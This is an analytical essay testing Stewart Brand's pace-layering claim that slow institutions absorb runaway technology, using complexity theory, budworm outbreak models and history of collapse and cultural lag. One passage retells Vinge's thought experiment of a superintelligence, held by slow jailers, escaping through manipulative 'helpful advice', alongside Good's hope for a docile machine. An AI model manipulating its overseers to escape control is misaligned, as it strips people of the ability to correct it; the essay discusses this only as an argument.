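# Can slow institutions absorb accelerating technology?

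## Brand's claim that civilization absorbs runaway technology

Pace layering is a model of how civilizations change that Stewart Brand set out in his 1999 book *The Clock of the Long Now*. Brand is an American writer who founded the *Whole Earth Catalog* and later co-founded the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking. He divides a civilization into six pace layers, ordered from fast to slow: fashion, commerce, infrastructure, governance, culture and nature. The fast layers try things out, while the slow ones keep some of what works and hold the rest in check. Brand thinks a civilization needs both, so he sees nothing wrong with laws and customs that change more slowly than technology.

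Near the end of his chapter on the layers, Brand applies the idea to runaway technology. In the lightly edited version on the Long Now Foundation site, which first appeared in a design journal in 2018, he writes that people need not fear "destabilizing positive-feedback loops (such as the Singularity) crashing the whole system", and that such disruption "can usually be isolated and absorbed". He writes little else on the point. His claim implies that slow institutions (laws, courts, agencies, customs and shared beliefs) protect a society from accelerating technology. If he is wrong, their slowness is a large part of the danger.

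Positive feedback is a loop in which a change causes more change in the same direction. If a microphone is too close to its own loudspeaker, it picks up a faint hum, the amplifier makes the hum louder, and the microphone picks up the louder hum, until the room is howling. Negative feedback is a loop in which a change triggers a response that opposes it. A thermostat, for example, turns the heating on when the room cools and off when it warms. The loudspeaker's howl stops growing once the amplifier reaches its maximum power, and Brand's claim about technology requires society to have some equivalent limit.

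### What the layers do for each other

Fashion, in which Brand includes art, changes by the week or faster. He affectionately calls it froth. Its experiments give commerce energy, as with the annual model change in cars, and occasionally a good idea reaches a slower layer, as when governments began to respond to opinion polls. Commerce both exploits and absorbs shocks, and it passes some of the resulting wealth and speed on to new infrastructure. It needs supervision because it otherwise easily becomes crime, as Brand thinks happened in some countries after Communism fell.

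Infrastructure includes roads, sewers and communication networks, and for Brand also education and science. All of these pay back too late for ordinary investors, so governments have to back them with guaranteed bonds or monopolies. In the Long Now Foundation's *Pace Layers framework*, a current summary of the model, governance restrains commerce and underwrites infrastructure. Brand also places charities and campaign groups at this level, and they provide one of his better examples of how a slow layer works. In the mid-20th century, groups such as Britain's National Trust made the preservation of old buildings a public cause. Shops and tenants could still change at commercial speed while the buildings remained. Even New York, once the American city most inclined to demolish its buildings, began to preserve its downtown.

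Culture changes over centuries, as do language and religion. Brand notes that the names of the months, which he assigns to governance, have varied a great deal in Europe since 1500, while the names of the zodiac signs have not changed in millennia. Nature, at the bottom, is slow for long stretches and then overwhelming. The Akkadian empire, by his account the world's first, lasted about a hundred years before a three-century drought destroyed it.

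Fast layers change slow ones through innovation and occasional revolution, while slow layers constrain fast ones. Brand considers the slow layers more powerful: "Fast gets all our attention, slow has all the power."

### Where the model came from

Brand took his idea of layers from the English architect Frank Duffy, and said in a joint talk with the forecaster Paul Saffo that "like all good things this was stolen" (Brand and Saffo, *Pace Layers Thinking*, 2015). In the early 1970s, Duffy described a commercial building as a set of layers with different lifespans. The shell lasts perhaps 50 years. Owners replace services such as wiring and plumbing about every 15 years and move interior walls every five to seven, while the furniture may shift monthly. Brand expanded Duffy's four layers to six in *How Buildings Learn* (1994), then drew a version for whole civilizations with the musician Brian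 Eno in 1996. A hand-drawn sketch from that December survives. After talking to Eno, Brand changed the top label from "Art" to "Fashion" and changed "Government" to "Governance".

Eno had suggested to Brand that civilizations with a long view build structures that absorb shocks. Brand saw how such structures could evolve, since every civilization suffers shocks and only those that absorb them survive. He also saw that this doesn't explain how the structures work, so he turned to the ecologists R. V. O'Neill and C. S. Holling, who had studied how the fast and slow parts of an ecosystem interact. In a conifer forest, a needle changes within a year, a stand of trees over a couple of centuries, and the surrounding biome over ten thousand years. Each larger unit limits what the smaller ones can do. The physicist Freeman Dyson described a human parallel in which people must survive on six timescales: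 the individual over years, the family over decades, the tribe or nation over centuries, the culture over millennia, the species over tens of millennia, and all life on Earth over eons.

These parallels are loose. Dyson's list explains why human loyalties conflict, not how a society handles a shock, and it matches Brand's six layers only near the bottom. The comparison with a building is more worrying, because an architect can make sure that a plumber can replace the pipes without tearing out the frame, and nobody did that for civilization. We still need to find out whether one of its layers can change without damaging the others.

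### Three senses of "Singularity"

Broadly, the Singularity is a point past which self-accelerating technology makes human affairs unpredictable or unable to continue as before. Writers define it differently, and Brand's reassurance is easier to believe under some definitions than others.

The earliest use of the term is second-hand. In *John von Neumann*, an obituary of the mathematician, his friend Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes it was making to how people live. These seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not continue as people knew it. Ulam describes the conversation in one sentence and does not mention intelligent machines or any other mechanism.

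In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1966) described a mechanism for runaway technology. He imagined a machine that could far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, which could presumably do the same again, and this positive feedback would produce an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, but he added the condition that it be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

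Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, gave the word "singularity" its modern meaning. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that the break would come when greater-than-human intelligence began to drive progress, whether it arose in computers, in networks, in people closely joined to machines, or through biology. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030, and he argued that people could not guess what would follow. In his notes for a later talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) compared people trying to imagine those events with a flatworm trying to imagine opera.

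Vinge read von Neumann as still thinking of normal progress. For Vinge, superhuman intelligence was the essence of the Singularity, and without it there would be only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He was thinking of the biologist Gunther Stent, who had predicted a golden age that would also be the end of progress. The remark is awkward for Brand because Vinge doubted that society would properly absorb even the mild version. But a society can live with a glut, and the science fiction writer Bruce Sterling thought ours already did. In *The Singularity*, Sterling (2004) told a Long Now audience that Vinge's phrase was a great description of their own times. He said the world was still intelligible, and that although computer networks had sped up wildly, water networks had not. That contrast slightly supports Brand, because one basic system sped up while another stayed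 about the same.

Brand (1999) uses the word "singularity" loosely. In *The Singularity*, he applies it to what happens if technology keeps accelerating, and the possible triggers include self-copying nanomachines and a merger of biology with computing as well as Vinge's superhuman minds. Self-improving chips or gene sequencers are processes inside a society, and one can picture laws and budgets slowing them down. Vinge's case adds an agent that can think about the laws and budgets. He asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over years of your own time, he argues, you could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free. Brand thinks the slow parts of a civilization hold the power, whereas Vinge's jailers lose because they are slow. I. J. Good's "docile enough" falls somewhere between the two, as a hope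 that the fast party will choose to help the slow one.

### The argument in four premises

Brand never writes his argument out in steps. Put in order, it needs four premises:

1. The parts of a civilization change at different speeds and have only loose links to one another.
2. The slow parts constrain the fast ones.
3. The fast parts take up shocks, so damage stays where it starts.
4. Self-reinforcing loops arise in the fast parts, and limits set by the slow parts stop them.

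Brand concludes that a society will usually absorb a runaway technology, meaning that it will keep its main functions even if the technology changes it and hurts some people badly.

The first three have a clear basis in Brand's chapter. He describes each layer as operating "somewhat independently" and responding mostly to its nearest neighbours. He says slow parts control fast ones "by constraint and constancy". He also takes from the ecologists the idea that when quick parts respond to a shock, slower parts can keep functioning without responding to it.

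However, links between layers that are loose enough to keep damage from spreading may also be too loose for a legislature to restrain a market. Brand needs links that pass constraint easily from slow layers to fast ones but pass harm poorly from fast to slow. Such links can exist. For example, a court can stop a company overnight, while the company may need decades to change the constitution. But this is a special arrangement, and Brand also holds that the fast layers reshape the slow ones through accumulated innovation and the occasional revolution. A technology that could lobby, persuade or simply make itself indispensable would be reshaping the slow layers in the same way.

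Brand offers least support for the fourth premise, even though the conclusion depends on it most. He writes that the layers together provide "corrective, stabilizing feedback" at many levels, which means negative feedback. He does not show that this feedback is stronger than the loop it has to oppose, or that it acts in time. Nor does he show that the loops start near the top. He classifies science as infrastructure, so a loop in which research speeds up research would begin halfway down. In an essay on the model in *Pace Layers*, Sterling goes lower still, listing artificial intelligence and Singularities among changes in nature, the bottom layer, alongside famine and earthquakes. He thinks the effects of change mostly travel upwards. If Sterling is right about the location, no slower layer lies beneath runaway technology to stop it, and the argument fails for the one example Brand names.

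A year after the book, Brand (2000) suggested in the *Time* article *Is Technology Moving Too Fast?* what might slow technology down: ageing populations tired of keeping up with new gadgets, religious groups that see new technologies as moral threats, and political movements that see them as economic or cultural threats. If enough buyers lose interest, the market for change disappears. He wrote that the new technologies are self-accelerating "but they are not self-determining", because their course depends on an agreement that society keeps renegotiating. He expected wild swings around a middle path that would be much slower than optimists hoped and much faster than pessimists thought people could bear.

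That is a real mechanism, but the same article gives two strong reasons to doubt it. Brand admits that free societies find it hard to slow a technology down, and that if one country gives it up, another will gladly take it over. Vinge had gone further, arguing that a law or custom against such machines just ensures that someone else builds them first. Brand also thinks the new technologies differ in kind from the old ones. The telephone, car, television and jet changed faster and faster for a while and then settled down, because each became more profitable to keep the same than to change. But each generation of computer chips goes straight into designing the next, and he thought biotechnology and nanotechnology worked the same way. If so, society's success in coping with the telephone is weak evidence that it will cope with these newer technologies.

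### What Brand concedes

Brand's "usually" leaves room for exceptions, and his chapter contains several. Fire, disease or human predation can upset his forest "sometimes all the way down to the biome level". If governance and culture allow commerce to push nature at a commercial pace, the forests, fisheries and aquifers are lost. In both cases a fast process overwhelms a slow one. The second case is more instructive because it shows that governance and culture have to act to constrain commerce, and can fail to do so.

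In Brand's other examples, the failure begins in governance, one of the slow layers. He writes that sudden change in governance leads to catastrophes like the French and Russian revolutions. The Soviet state ignored the limits of culture and nature while forcing commerce and art to follow the pace of its five-year plans. This cut it off from both support and innovation, which Brand thinks doomed it. So for him, speeding up government is not an obvious answer to fast technology. The Long Now Foundation summary says that governance can be innovative and responsive, but that sudden changes in any slow layer are probably a mistake.

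The diagram shows a *healthy* civilization, and the text uses the adjectives "robust", "adaptable" and "durable". Brand's claim therefore depends on the layers working as they should, and it doesn't establish that ours do. It could also become circular. If the only sign of a healthy civilization is that it absorbs its shocks, then healthy civilizations absorb shocks by definition, and the claim can't help predict whether a civilization will absorb the next one.

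The same book's chapter on the Singularity is much darker. Brand calls the Singularity "a frightening prospect for humanity" and says it could tear society apart, with some people riding the newest technology out of sight while the rest are pulled along by something they can no longer see. He assumes that people will "somehow dodge it or finesse it", and says one way to do so is to give early warning and begin to build in correctives, which the chapter on pace layers treats as already in place.

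Brand commissioned the magazine version of Vinge's essay, *Technological Singularity* (1993). In his introduction to it, he wrote that the idea had haunted him since he read Vinge's fiction, and that acceleration was already distorting human institutions. When he presented the book at the South by Southwest festival, he showed the audience his diagrams of fast and slow layers. According to the Austin Chronicle's *Keeping the World Safe for Internet Time*, he also called a social Singularity a possible extinction event in that talk.

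One person could perhaps hold both views if the layers are correctives that work only when people maintain them, and if early warning is part of that maintenance. Brand may also have meant "usually" to allow for the Singularity as the exception, but that is hard to reconcile with his using it as the example of something not to fear. Most likely, he held the reassurance as a default, with moderate confidence, and stated it more firmly than he believed it.

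By 2024 Brand's worry had mostly gone. *Elements of a Durable Civilization* (Brand, 2024), an essay adapted from a talk to the Santa Fe Institute, lists artificial intelligence among supposed existential threats, along with the Y2K computer bug, nuclear war, and both over- and under-population. Brand grants that most of these are serious, but thinks it is an exaggeration to say that any of them will certainly end human civilization. He thinks global civilization's complexity makes it robust, not fragile as many people assume, and offers the pace layers as part of the explanation. The essay also adds a line to his old slogans: "Fast absorbs shocks, slow integrates shocks."

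Brand states the model more boldly here but claims less about risk. Very few people who worry about AI think it *certain* to end civilization. Someone who put the chance at one in five could accept Brand's sentence about certainty and still be alarmed. The 1999 claim, that such loops can usually be isolated and absorbed, was more informative because it gave some idea of how often that happens.

### What would count as a test

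At the 2015 talk, an audience member asked about the diagram, and Brand replied, "This is a data free document." Brand and Saffo's hosts suggest in their write-up that the diagram may have lasted partly because it contains no facts that could go out of date. The lack of data is acceptable for designers and managers, who have used the diagram widely, but it is more worrying when the question is whether a civilization will survive.

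Sterling is blunter, writing that pace layering is unscientific because nobody can falsify or quantify it, and that it is "basically a form of Californian mysticism". He uses it anyway because the results are plausible and sound like common sense. Plausibility is weak support, though, since an account that fits every outcome will always sound plausible, and pace layering does seem to fit a great deal. Readers of *Clock of the Long Now* can take comfort from it about runaway technology, while *When a sector goes too fast, it loses support* (2026), a blog post on the AI industry's rapid pace, uses the same layers to support the warning in its title.

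Sterling is right about the diagram as it stands, but he is probably too pessimistic about the ideas behind it, because researchers can measure most of the parts. They can count how often a legislature amends its statutes or a firm replaces its products, and time how long a change in one takes to show up in the other. A testable version would have to use such measurements to fix the layers and their order before any shock arrives. At present, even people sympathetic to the model disagree about the order. Brand says governance changes more slowly than infrastructure, while Sterling says it changes faster, arguing that bureaucracies and oil pipelines outlast politicians. Both may be right, in different countries or for different kinds of law.

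The model would also have to specify where shocks go. In Brand's chapter, the fast layers respond to a disturbance so that the slow ones can ignore it, while in the foundation's summary, governance absorbs shocks from the faster layers above it. A burst of change in commerce should therefore leave courts and agencies largely undisturbed on the first account, but reach them and shrink there on the second. Both accounts imply that disturbances should get smaller as they pass into slower layers, which engineers call damping. If researchers repeatedly found that disturbances grew instead, that would cast serious doubt on the model.

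For runaway technology, the prediction would have to name the limit, such as electricity, legal permission, trained staff or public patience. The loop should slow as it meets that limit and speed up again if someone relaxes it. A technology would count against Brand if it kept accelerating while the limit tightened, or if it removed the limit, either through a design that avoids it or by changing the minds of those who enforce it. "Usually" also needs a number, or at least stated conditions under which it stops being true, such as how fast a loop must run before a legislature or a court can no longer respond in time. Whoever runs the test must decide beforehand what counts as absorption, because survivors will be inclined to say afterward that the technology was absorbed.

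## How slow parts of a system restrain fast ones

Brand's first premise, that a civilization consists of loosely linked parts moving at different speeds, is a special case of an older idea about complex systems. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, the American economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon (1962) stated that idea precisely and told a story to explain why such systems are so common.

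In Herbert Simon's parable, two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, make watches of about 1,000 parts each, and customers keep phoning them. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls apart. Hora builds stable units of about ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and makes a watch from ten of the larger units, so he loses only the unit he is working on when he takes a call. If there is a 1% chance of a call each time either man adds a part, Tempus finishes about 44 of every million watches he starts, while Hora finishes nine out of ten of his units. Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long as Hora to make a watch.

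Simon inferred that systems made of stable parts are common because other complex systems rarely have time to form. He also applied the idea to history, though he called this fanciful and left historians to judge it. When Alexander the Great died, his empire broke up into some of the large states that had gone into it, but no further. That is mildly encouraging for Brand, since it suggests that damage can stop at the edge of a stable part. But in Simon's story of the watchmaker Hora, stable parts only limit the work lost when the telephone rings and do not prevent the interruption. The story explains why a system comes in parts, but not whether one part can hold another back.

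### Strong links inside, weak links between

Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the links between its parts are weak, but not negligible, compared with the links inside them. Each part of such a system behaves almost independently of the others over a short time, but over a long time it responds to their overall state only.

His example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Walls that insulate well but not perfectly divide it into rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first, the temperature varies widely from cubicle to cubicle. A few hours later, the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, so one thermometer per room is enough to follow the changes from then on. The rooms may still differ a great deal, but after several days the whole building is at almost one temperature.

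This example illustrates Brand's first premise well and shows one way differences in speed can arise. Coupling is how strongly and how quickly a change in one part of a system affects another. A room's average temperature changes slowly because the room is weakly coupled to the others. The example doesn't support the second premise, that slow parts constrain fast ones, because no room in the building governs another. Simon explicitly used the word "hierarchy" for any system of parts within parts, including those in which no part is subordinate to another.

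The walls also delay the heat without stopping it. A hot room eventually warms the whole building, but this does no harm because a fixed amount of heat spreads over a larger space. A fire in one cubicle would keep producing heat, so the same walls would only delay the damage.

Simon thought near-decomposability was very common in social systems. In a firm, most people deal with a few superiors, subordinates and colleagues, so the boundaries between departments work much like the walls between rooms. The price of a commodity depends mainly on the prices and quantities of a few others, plus some overall measure of economic activity. He admitted that household consumption is an exception because it has strong links to most of the economy. He also pointed out that distance matters less when telephone wires permit strong links between places far apart. A technology that most industries used at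 once would be a second exception, and societies might become less decomposable as they adopted it. Simon's mathematics makes this a real possibility, because very few conceivable systems are nearly decomposable.

### Levels that constrain and levels that revolt

Brand drew on ecologists who had developed hierarchy theory to make sense of ecosystems. *A hierarchical concept of ecosystems* (O'Neill, DeAngelis and colleagues, 1986) attributes an ecosystem's organization to differences in the rates of its processes, so an ecologist can sort the ecosystem into levels by measuring how fast things happen in it. A leaf opens and closes its pores within minutes, while the tree grows taller over decades. On a given afternoon, the tree's height is a fixed condition for the leaf. The leaf's adjustments average out over the season, and only the average affects the tree's growth.

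This gives a fairly precise meaning to Brand's "constraint and constancy". The slow part stays the same, and the fast part has to work within it. But constancy doesn't always constrain. A stable currency is one of the most constant features of a well-run economy, and it mostly helps commerce go faster. To know whether a slow part restrains a fast one, we need to know how it affects the fast one as well as how long it stays the same.

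Holling, the other ecologist Brand cites, worked with the ecologist Lance Gunderson to extend hierarchy theory into an account of how systems break down and recover, which they called panarchy. *Understanding the Complexity of Economic, Ecological, and Social Systems* (Holling, 2001) applies it to people as well as forests. In panarchy, each level of a system goes through a cycle in which it grows, slowly accumulates resources and becomes more rigid, breaks down quickly, and then reorganizes. Holling and Gunderson described two kinds of link between the levels. In a "revolt", a breakdown at a small, fast level spreads to a larger, slower one, as when a ground fire climbs into the crown of a tree and then burns the whole stand. This is most likely when the slower level is in its rigid stage. In "remember", the slower level supplies what the faster one needs to recover, such as the seeds and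 surviving trees from which a burnt patch regrows.

In panarchy, remembering helps a system rebuild after a collapse but does not slow the collapse itself, so it differs from Brand's "slow remembers" despite the similar wording. *From Complex Regions to Complex Worlds* (Holling, 2004) describes panarchy as the process by which ecological and social systems grow, adapt, transform "and, in the end, collapse". A person could therefore accept the whole theory and still expect fast levels to bring down slow ones from time to time. The theory also makes long-established institutions look less reassuring than they do in Brand's chapter, because age and rigidity expose a slow level to revolt. Panarchy does not include an estimate of how often revolts succeed.

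### The condition a fast part must meet

A pair of equations makes the relation between fast and slow exact:

dx/dt = f(x, y)

dy/dt = e g(x, y)

Here x is the state of the fast part and y the state of the slow part. The functions f and g give the direction and rate of change of each part, which can depend on the state of both. Because e is positive and small, y changes far more slowly than x. When e is small enough, the system has timescale separation, so we can analyze the fast part as if the slow part were nearly fixed, and the slow part as if the fast part had already settled.

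Ludwig, Jones and Holling (1978), in *Qualitative Analysis of Insect Outbreak Systems*, used timescale separation to study the spruce budworm, a caterpillar that strips the needles from fir and spruce trees in eastern North America. They first held the forest fixed and worked out the level at which the insect population would settle. Then they let the forest change slowly and assumed that the population was always at the settled level for the current state of the forest.

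The method works only if x settles when y stays fixed. This requires a value of x at which f(x, y) is zero, so that x stops changing. Small departures from that value must also die away, which happens if f is positive just below it and negative just above it. The fast part, x, must start close enough to that value to move toward it. Under these conditions, x follows the settled value as y slowly changes, so the slow part governs the fast one.

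Ludwig and colleagues include the condition in their definition of "fast". When they call the budworm fast, they mean that its numbers converge rapidly to a stable level for any given state of the forest. Brand calls a layer fast if it changes quickly, whether or not it settles. The difference matters for runaway technology, which changes quickly and doesn't settle.

Suppose an industry of size x would grow at rate r if left alone, and regulation reduces that rate by y, so that dx/dt = (r - y)x. While the rules stay the same, the industry shrinks towards zero if y is larger than r and grows exponentially if y is smaller. Now suppose there are no rules at first, but they tighten in proportion to the industry's size, so that dy/dt = ex. Growth eventually stops, but by then the industry has grown by r²/(2e). Halving e, which measures how fast the legislature responds, therefore doubles the total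 increase in size. Even this result assumes that the rules keep tightening as long as the industry is growing, and that the industry doesn't influence them.

Slowness alone therefore doesn't guarantee control. In this example, whether the industry is under control depends on the strength of the drag, while the slowness of the rules only determines how long a mistake lasts. Brand's second premise needs a condition, that slow parts restrain fast ones as long as they keep the fast parts in a state where they settle. A slow part can meet that condition for decades and then stop meeting it.

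### The budworm and the ageing forest

Budworm numbers can rise several hundredfold within a few years, while a balsam fir takes seven to ten years to replace its foliage and lives for 100 to 150 years. When budworm caterpillars are scarce, birds mostly eat other things and find the caterpillars only by chance. As the caterpillars become more common, the birds learn to look for them. Beyond a certain density, the birds are eating as much as they can, and because they defend territories, their own numbers don't rise much either. Birds therefore eat the largest share of caterpillars at intermediate densities.

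In scaled form, the equation for the insects is:

dx/dt = Rx(1 - x/Q) - x²/(1 + x²)

Here x is the density of insects, measured in units of the density at which birds eat half as much as they can. Q is the density the foliage could feed, in the same units, and R is the insects' growth rate relative to the birds' capacity to eat them. The first term is the insects' growth, which slows as food runs short, and the second is the loss to birds, which levels off at 1.

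When R = 0.5 and Q = 10, the insect population holds steady at x = 0 and wherever (x - 2)(x² - 8x + 5) = 0, because growth equals loss there. The nonzero solutions are x ≈ 0.68, x = 2 and x ≈ 7.3. At x = 1, growth is 0.45 and the loss to birds is 0.5, so the population falls to about 0.68. At x = 3, growth is 1.05 and the loss is 0.9, so the population rises until food limits it at about 7.3. The same forest can therefore hold either a few insects or an outbreak, depending on whether the population starts below or above 2.

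Then the forest grows. Birds search branches, and a maturing forest gives the same birds more and more branches to search. Ludwig and colleagues showed that R rises in proportion to the area of branches while Q stays the same. With Q still at 10, the steady states move as follows:

| R | Low state | Threshold | Outbreak state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.39 | none | none |
| 0.50 | 0.68 | 2.0 | 7.3 |
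| 0.55 | 0.93 | 1.4 | 7.7 |
| 0.60 | none | none | 7.9 |

The forest initially keeps the insect population low, but its growth eventually removes that restraint. Past about R = 0.56, the low state and the threshold merge and disappear, and the population rises to the outbreak level without any shock.

The approach to that point is hard to see from outside. The insects are only about a third more common at R = 0.55 than at R = 0.50, but an increase of about 50% in their numbers is now enough to start an outbreak, where it previously took an almost threefold increase. Abbott, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *Fast and slow advances toward a deeper integration of theory and empiricism*, point out that a random jump in numbers can therefore cause an outbreak while the forest stays the same, and that a system of this kind can look settled for a long time while heading toward a sudden change. This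 weakens one of the more natural arguments for Brand, that civilizations have already absorbed many shocks, because a forest can also stay quiet for thirty years while getting closer to an outbreak.

An outbreak can continue even after the forest returns to its earlier condition. With Q at 10, the outbreak state disappears only when R falls below about 0.38, so the insects stay abundant if R returns to 0.50, even though they were once scarce at that value. Scientists call this dependence on past states hysteresis. For the same reason, a government that lets a restraint lapse may find that reinstating the rule does not bring back the earlier situation.

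The real forest is more extreme than the example. From field data, Ludwig and colleagues put Q at about 300 and R in a fully grown forest at 0.994. At that Q, the low state vanishes at about R = 0.5, when the forest has roughly half its full area of branches. Several more years pass before the insects become noticeably more common. The trees can't support the outbreak that follows. The estimated ratio of the energy the insects take to the energy the trees produce is 0.71, and in the equations no balance is possible above 0.25. The forest collapses, and then the insects do too, for lack of food. Brand's slogan that slow has all the power is true here in the sense that the insects can't outlive the trees for long, which would be little comfort to a civilization.

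People in New Brunswick tried to improve on this by spraying insecticide. The spraying killed enough insects to keep the trees alive, and the trees went on feeding the insects. Ludwig and colleagues call the result a "perpetual outbreak".

The birds do nearly all the restraining in this system, and they respond quickly. The forest, which is the slow part, only determines how effective they are. Most laws probably work in a similar way, because they depend on inspectors, police and courts to enforce them. If an industry grows tenfold while the number of inspectors stays fixed, most of the restraint is lost even though the law hasn't changed.

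All of this rests on a fairly rough model. Ludwig and colleagues checked it mainly against a detailed computer simulation standing in for the real forest, and their equations can produce only one outbreak before someone has to restart them with young trees. *A model of an Outbreak*, a guide to a close relative of the model, warns that the relative's biology is not very solid because it leaves out parasites and disease. The outbreaks are real, however, and the same guide lists three in the 20th century, around 1910, 1940 and 1970, which stripped 10, 25 and 55 million hectares. The jump in the model also depends on the value of Q. If Q were below about 5.2, the insects would increase smoothly as the forest grew. The budworm case therefore shows that a slow part of a system can release a fast one abruptly, but not how often this happens elsewhere.

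### From forests to societies

Simon began his lecture by warning that an analogy can help or mislead, depending on whether the similarity is significant or superficial. He claimed only that his theories might have "relevance" to other systems, and thought "application" too strong a word. The philosopher Paul Cilliers, introducing a later reprint of the paper, recalled that the idea of hierarchy came under pressure once people began to apply complexity theory to social systems and organizations.

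Some of the doubts came from ecology itself. In August 1999, the year Brand's book appeared, O'Neill gave a lecture criticizing the habit of treating an ecosystem as a self-regulating machine. The published version, *Is It Time to Bury the Ecosystem Concept?* (O'Neill, 2001), argues that nobody can call an ecosystem stable without saying how large it is and over what period, because an overwhelming disturbance is almost certain if the period is long enough. It also argues that much of what looks like self-repair comes from outside. A damaged patch of forest recovers because seeds and animals arrive from the surrounding forest, and the same patch standing alone may not recover. This makes it harder to reason from past civilizations, which had neighbours, to a global one that has none.

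O'Neill thought restraint could also be dangerous. When people put out every small wildfire, the landscape becomes more uniform and large fires become more likely. As a local ecosystem develops more internal feedback, it copes better with familiar disturbances but worse with a change in conditions. An institution that has adapted closely to the technologies of its time might have the same weakness. If so, its good record with those technologies would be poor evidence of how it would handle a different kind.

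O'Neill's most damaging point for Brand is his complaint that ecologists usually treated humans as an outside disturbance, although humans change the physical environment, the rates of natural processes and the mix of species. If he was right, the theory Brand borrowed to describe a system made up of people had left people out.

Unlike insects and trees, people can foresee change, which helps Brand's case to some extent. A legislature can hire inspectors before an industry grows, or pass a law that takes effect only when the industry reaches a certain size. In the two-speed model, y would then respond to where x is heading as well as to where it is, so a slow process can be good enough if it starts early.

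But the people in the fast part can see ahead too. A company that expects a new rule can lobby against it or move abroad before it takes effect. Budworms can't influence the birds that eat them in this way. Once both sides act on their expectations, f and g are no longer fixed, because people keep changing them. The outcome then depends on who sees further ahead and who can act sooner, which ecology can't help us predict.

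Social scientists have raised a related objection to resilience theory, the wider body of work that includes panarchy. They argue that it treats a society as a single system with shared purposes, and so plays down power and conflict. It makes sense to ask what keeps a forest going without asking who benefits, but people in a society disagree about whether to keep a given limit on commerce, and whichever side wins may call the result stability. Critics also worry that treating collapse and renewal as natural stages draws attention away from the decisions that led to the collapse.

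This objection doesn't refute Brand, who knew that governance can fail to restrain commerce. But it makes his second premise look less like a law of systems and more like a description of which side has been winning. People fight over the coupling between governments and markets, whereas the insulation in Simon's building stays the same whatever the temperature of the rooms. A market that grows very fast gives one side more resources for that fight.

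These objections weaken the condition on the fast part less than the rest of the analogy, because the condition comes from the mathematics and not from the ecology. We can check whether any technology meets it by asking whether the technology would level off if laws, budgets and customs stayed as they are. On Brand's account, the telephone did level off and computer chips did not. If he was right about chips, they are fast in his sense but not in the sense Ludwig and colleagues needed.

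## What counts as absorbing a shock

A technology that never levels off might still change a society without destroying it. Whether Brand would then be right depends on what he means by "absorbed," which he doesn't define. In the chapter on the Long Now Foundation site, he writes that systems under stress "yield as if they were soft" instead of breaking. That description fits a system that still works afterwards, like a squeezed sponge, but also one that is ruined, like the front of a crashed car.

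### Absorption, recovery and collapse

A society absorbs a shock if it keeps performing its main functions, such as feeding people and settling disputes, whatever else changes. Absorbing a shock is easily confused with recovering, adapting or transforming. Suppose a river floods a town. If the courts and markets stay open throughout, the town has absorbed the flood. If they close and reopen a year later, it has recovered. If the town then moves its houses uphill so that the next flood does less damage, it has adapted. If it gives up farming and becomes a fishing port with new leaders, it has transformed. A town can also absorb one flood after another without adapting, and suffer the same losses each time.

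The American archaeologist Joseph Tainter, in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), defines collapse as a rapid loss of a society's established level of organization. The society must have had that level, or been developing towards it, for more than one or two generations, and it must lose a substantial part of it within a few decades. Afterwards it has fewer specialized occupations, less central control and less trade, and each government rules a smaller territory. Tainter classes anything slower or milder as decline. The Byzantine and Ottoman empires declined, because stronger neighbours took over their land piece by piece.

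This definition measures how organized a society is, not how many people die. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people between 1347 and 1351, but kings, courts and the Church carried on, so it did not cause a collapse in Tainter's sense. He even argues that collapse can make economic sense, because if officials and armies take more from people than they give back, people may do better without them. He sees no comfort in this for an industrial society, where most people can't grow their own food and a collapse would almost certainly bring "overwhelming loss of life".

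Brand's 2024 essay uses a much looser standard. "Civilizations come and go," Brand writes. "Civilization continues." He says regional civilizations die all the time, but civilization as a human practice has continued without a gap since the first cities. By that standard, the world has absorbed every shock in recorded history, including the fall of the western Roman Empire. Rome failed if a particular society has to keep its organization, and medieval Europe failed too if most people also have to survive. Brand's 1999 phrase about "crashing the whole system" suggests he meant the loosest standard. His readers are probably more worried about their own society and families.

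Tainter gives Brand some support even on the stricter standard. He doubts that single catastrophes explain past collapses, because complex societies routinely cope with catastrophes, and he thinks a society that can't recover from one must already be economically weak. He attributes this weakness to diminishing returns, with each new layer of officials, soldiers or irrigation works costing more and achieving less than the last. If he is right, to predict whether a society will absorb a technology, we would need to know how much the society has in reserve as well as how powerful the technology is.

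### Ogburn's cultural lag

In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn tried to measure what people suffer while their society adjusts. He separated material culture, such as houses, machines and factories, from the customs and laws people use to live with it. He argued that in modern times material culture usually changes first and the customs and laws follow after a delay, which he called cultural lag.

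His main example was industrial accidents. When people worked with simple tools, accidents were few, and an injured worker could sue a negligent employer. As factories and railways spread, judges gave employers new defences, beginning with an English case in 1837 and an American one in 1841. An employer could avoid paying by showing that the worker had accepted the risk when taking the job, was partly at fault, or was hurt through a fellow worker's mistake. In New York in the first decade of the 20th century, employers' insurers paid out on only about one in eight reported injuries.

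Workers' compensation laws replaced this system with almost automatic payments that didn't depend on proving fault. Ogburn judged that the United States needed such laws by some point between 1850 and 1870. No state had a general one in force before 1910, and 42 of the 48 had one by January 1922. Ogburn dated the correction to 1915, a lag of about half a century. He applied the 1913 accident rate to earlier decades and estimated that industrial accidents killed 300,000 men between 1870 and 1910.

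American society arguably absorbed the factory, because society's main functions continued and the law eventually adapted. But workers and their families bore the losses until it did. The legal change also fits poorly with Brand's description of slow layers as continuous. Legislatures changed the old rules only piecemeal for decades, and then nearly every state replaced them within about ten years.

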